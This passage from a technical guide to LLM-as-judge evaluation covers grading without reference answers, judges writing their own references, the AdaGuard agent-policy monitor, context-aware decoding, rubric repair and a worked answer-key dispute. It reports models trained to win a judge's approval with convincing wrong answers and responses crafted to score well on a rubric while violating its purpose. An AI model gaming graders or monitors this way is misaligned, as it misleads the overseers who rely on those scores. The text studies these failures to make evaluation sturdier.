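
If a designer leaves out a reference answer they distrust, the evaluator has to rely on its own knowledge and may grade too leniently. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested this in three languages. They first checked what each judge knew about the task, then varied whether the prompt included the reference and where it appeared. Without a reference, the judges tended to pass wrong answers. Adding one reversed up to 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and on a sample that people had also graded, the changes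 generally brought the judges closer to the human verdicts.

The 85% is a maximum, but other work also finds that judges are generous without a reference. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that the ratings of 12 judges bunched near the top of the scale, because most responses look strong in isolation. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), a Qwen judge accepted 70–80% of untrained models' answers to factual questions, although many were wrong. Models trained on its verdicts learned to answer every question, even when they should have said they didn't know. A stricter threshold can make such a judge accept as many answers as an answer key would, but not necessarily the same ones.

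Kranti and Vajjala recommend grading a sample with references before relying on a judge that doesn't use them. The sample's references must be reliable, so a designer who distrusts the answer key should have a person check those entries first. This takes much less work than checking the whole key, and grading the sample shows how many wrong answers the judge would pass without references.

### When the judge writes its own reference

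If no reference exists, the judge can answer the question first and grade against its own answer. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) tried this with 11 judges in *Do Before You Judge*. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, this method beat ordinary step-by-step judging only for judges that could answer more than about half of the questions correctly themselves. They expect this threshold to vary between datasets. They also warn that a judge whose own answer is wrong will mark a correct answer as wrong.

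Writing down its own answer first helps a capable judge, because a judge that sees the candidate's answer first tends to go along with it. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, gave Qwen3-4B wrong answers to school maths problems, written by a model that had learned to win the judge's approval. The judge passed 71.9% of them even when the prompt told it to redo the calculation, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before making any comparison. It could solve 93% of these problems by itself, so most of the wrong answers it had passed were to problems it could solve.

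Writing an answer first also limits one kind of error. If the judge reaches its answer independently and passes only exact matches, it can pass a wrong candidate only by making the same mistake. So

false positive rate ≤ 1 − a

where a is the judge's accuracy on the problems that the candidate gets wrong. The limit is useful only if a is high. In a programming test, Zhou let judges pick the best of 16 programs and compared their pass rate with the share of chosen programs that really worked. For a judge with 8 billion parameters, writing a solution first narrowed the gap from 38 points to 23. For one with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, it widened the gap from 59 points to 64.

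An answer that the evaluator wrote itself adds no evidence beyond the evaluator's own belief. In the earlier yes/no example, where the key is right 97% of the time and the evaluator 90% of the time, a disputed entry had a 78% chance of being right, or odds of about 32 to 9. Suppose the evaluator now writes down its answer, labels it "reference" and counts it as another source with 90% accuracy. It would multiply the odds against the key by 9 again, to 32 to 81, and conclude that the key has only a 29% chance of being right. But the written answer is wrong whenever the evaluator's belief is wrong, so the correct figure is still 78%. In 1,000 such disputes, an evaluator that made this mistake would override about 780 correct entries.

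When a key exists, the evaluator's own answer is more useful for finding disputed entries than for settling them.

### Training on changed policies

Lee and colleagues suggested training graders on references that conflict with what the graders know, though their experiments changed only the prompt. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to monitors. Its training set has 10,939 examples, each pairing a policy of 1 to 100 rules with a record of what an agent did. In some examples, the researchers kept the record and changed a permission, threshold or exception in the policy. In others, they kept the policy and changed what the agent did, for instance by having it refuse a request it had carried out. They also shuffled and renumbered the rules so that the model would learn to ignore their order and numbering.

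AdaGuard writes a short analysis and then lists the rules that the agent broke. It first learned by imitating worked examples. In a second stage, it produced eight responses to each case, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. An exactly correct list scored 1, an unusable response scored −1, and a partly correct list usually scored in between. The list received two thirds of the weight in this stage so that a long analysis wouldn't outweigh it.

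The next table shows results on 1,000 test cases, half of which are violations, and on an outside test called DynaBench. The error counts are calculated from the published rates and include unusable outputs.

| Monitor | Accuracy | Violations missed | False alarms | Accuracy on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-8B | 89.5% | 89 | 16 | 76.8% |
| Jev | 82.4% | 59 | 117 | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 31 | 208 | 83.1% |
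| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1% | 135 | 224 | 80.1% |

AdaGuard is the most accurate on the first test. It raises 192 fewer false alarms than GPT-5.2 but misses 58 more violations, so it is the better choice only if a missed violation is less than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm. A company that considers a missed violation 20 times as bad should prefer GPT-5.2.

The first test also favours AdaGuard, because its cases come from the same process as the training data. AdaGuard did worse than the other three on DynaBench. Feng and colleagues ran no controlled comparison to show which part of the training helped, so the changed policies may have contributed less than the headline score suggests. They advise keeping human review for decisions with serious consequences.

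A designer could build similar training data for a grader from the paired instructions used to test it. In each pair, one instruction is to match the reference answer and the other is to judge the truth. The data would include both right and wrong reference answers. Training on false statements has other risks. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) found that simple fine-tuning on made-up premises taught models shortcuts or damaged their factual knowledge. The models still tended either to ignore the premise or to follow it too far. Anyone who trains a grader this way should test its factual knowledge before and after.

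### Strengthening the prompt's influence on each word

A designer who runs the model can also change how it chooses words. A language model gives every possible next word a probability. Context-aware decoding calculates these probabilities twice, with and without the supplied text, and boosts the words that the text made more likely:

q(y) ∝ p₁(y) × [p₁(y) / p₀(y)]^α

Here p₁(y) is the probability of word y with the text, p₀(y) is its probability without the text, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. Suppose a model gives "Columbus" 90% and "Cleveland" 10% without the text, but 50% each with a text that names Cleveland. With α = 1, Cleveland's probability rises from 50% to 90%.

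The boost can do harm when there is no conflict. *Mitigating Context-Memory Conflicts in LLMs through Dynamic Cognitive Reconciliation Decoding* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this on two question sets. NQ-Swap uses passages with substituted answers, which the model should repeat, and TriviaQA is an ordinary set of questions. The figures are the percentages of questions that Llama3-8B answered correctly.

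| Method | NQ-Swap | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 47.2 | 88.6 |
| Context-aware decoding | 56.0 | 55.8 |
| Boost only when a classifier predicts a conflict | 65.3 | 88.0 |

Context-aware decoding gained 9 points on the first test and lost 33 on the second. *CoCoA* (2025) attributes such losses to a fixed boost that over-corrects when the text and the model already agree. Zhou and colleagues avoid most of these losses with a small classifier that predicts conflicts from how strongly the model attends to the supplied text, and turns on the boost only when it predicts one.

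NQ-Swap treats the passage as right by definition, so it can't test cases where the passage is wrong and the designer wants the truth. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested such cases with questions each model could already answer. Under methods that strengthen the context's influence, models gave the right answer less than 6% of the time after reading a false passage. The paper's own method compares the model's highest word probability with and without the passage, and favours the passage only if it makes the model more confident. This raised the figure to only between 16% and 33%.

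These experiments tested question answering, so the effect on grading is uncertain. If it is similar, a fixed boost could suit a grader that must match a defining key, but it would make a grader with an evidential key repeat more of the key's errors. Repeating the reference in the prompt is simpler and doesn't require access to the model's probabilities, but it has much the same drawback. The more closely an evaluator follows the text it receives, the more it matters who can write that text. AdaGuard therefore takes its policy from the system instruction and treats the agent's record as untrusted evidence.

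### Repairing the rubric

Sometimes an evaluator follows a rubric faithfully, but the rubric itself is flawed. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rubric that asks for a "helpful, factual, and clear" reply. A judge using it might give a high score to a fluent answer that promises a 60-day return window, even though the shop's policy allows 30 days for electronics. The paper's method keeps the judge fixed and edits the rubric, so any systematic change in the scores comes from the edit.

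PReMISE first audits a rubric by checking whether each criterion is clear and covers a single behaviour, whether different judges reach the same scores, whether the scores predict which responses people prefer, and whether a bad response can score well by exploiting the wording. For the last check, one model sees a criterion and writes responses meant to score highly while violating its purpose. The judge scores them out of 10, and another model, which doesn't see the scores, decides whether each response violates the purpose. Before repair, 46.4% of the attempts scored at least 7 and were judged to be violations.

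A repair might cap the score of any response that invents a fact, state what the judge shouldn't reward, or split one criterion in two. PReMISE accepts a repair only if fewer exploits succeed and agreement between judges stays above a set floor. These repairs cut successful exploits to 36.0% and hardly changed agreement between the judges. A separate repair drops criteria that don't favour the responses people prefer. It raised the judges' accuracy at predicting preferences from 65.0% to 68.6%.

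The two improvements came from different versions of the rubric. The version that was harder to exploit predicted preferences with 64.9% accuracy, and the version that predicted them best still let 43.2% of exploits through. A designer has to choose between them or test a combination. The exploit rates are approximate, because a majority of three people agreed with only 72.7% of the violations that the checking model reported.

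Roy and colleagues don't intend the method for safety limits or other rules that should override preferences. Customers would probably prefer a shop that refunds $60 without asking a manager, but that doesn't justify deleting the $50 limit. Whoever owns the rubric should approve each edit, especially one that removes a criterion.

### One disputed answer, from verdict to corrected key

For the question about the largest city in Ohio, the key lists only "Cleveland", and a candidate answers "Columbus". If the designer wants to know whether answers are true but allows only reviewers to change the key, the evaluator follows the key for now and reports its disagreement in separate fields.

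| Field | Output |
|---|---|
| Verdict under the standard | Incorrect |
| Does the evaluator believe the standard? | No, its own answer is "Columbus" |
| Confidence in its own answer | 97% |
| A fact someone can check | Columbus had more people than Cleveland in the 1990 census |
| Escalate? | Yes, the entry may be out of date |

Human graders have used a simpler version of this. The guidelines in *Judging the Judges* let annotators mark an answer "maybe correct" or "maybe incorrect" so that someone could review it later. A single mark doesn't show whether the annotator doubts the candidate answer or the answer key, so the table records the verdict and the belief separately.

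The fields should come from separate calls to the model. In the first call, the evaluator sees only the question and gives its answer and confidence. This call is needed only once per question, however many systems are being tested. In the second call, the evaluator sees the key and the candidate and returns the verdict. This call should start a new conversation, because GPT-5.5 was less willing to follow a supplied claim after answering the question earlier in the same conversation. Ordinary software then compares the evaluator's answer with the key. This finds a conflict even if the evaluator doesn't mention it, as most of Shah and colleagues' judges didn't. If the answers differ, the evaluator should use a third call to give a fact that a reviewer can check.

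The software also decides whether to escalate, because the evaluator's stated 97% confidence may be too high. Suppose reviewers have settled 100 earlier disputes in which the evaluator reported more than 95% confidence, and they sided with it in 60. Based on that record, choosing either side here would be wrong at least 40% of the time. If a wrong verdict costs $20, a reliable review is worth up to $8 (40% of $20), so the software sends the case to a reviewer who costs $5.

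The reviewer should be a person or a model with better information, because another model may share the evaluator's errors, as Rao and Callison-Burch found. In this example, the reviewer is a person who sees the question and both answers in random order, without knowing which came from the key. She checks the census and finds that Cleveland had slightly more people in 1980, but Columbus has had more since 1990. She records that she took "city" to mean the city itself, because metropolitan areas rank differently.

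The reviewer replaces "Cleveland" with "Columbus" in the key, a colleague checks the change, and the key gets a new version number. The software then regrades every response to the question. Suppose 12 systems answered it, eight with Columbus, three with Cleveland and one with Toledo. The three Cleveland answers, which passed under the old key, now fail, and the eight Columbus answers now pass. The Toledo answer fails under both keys. She also searches the key for other population rankings, since an author who used an old source once may have used it again.

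The dispute then goes into the record that the software uses to interpret the evaluator's confidence. The evaluator has now won 61 of the 101 cases in that record. If the census had supported Cleveland, the key and the verdict would not have changed, and the evaluator would have won 60 of the 101.
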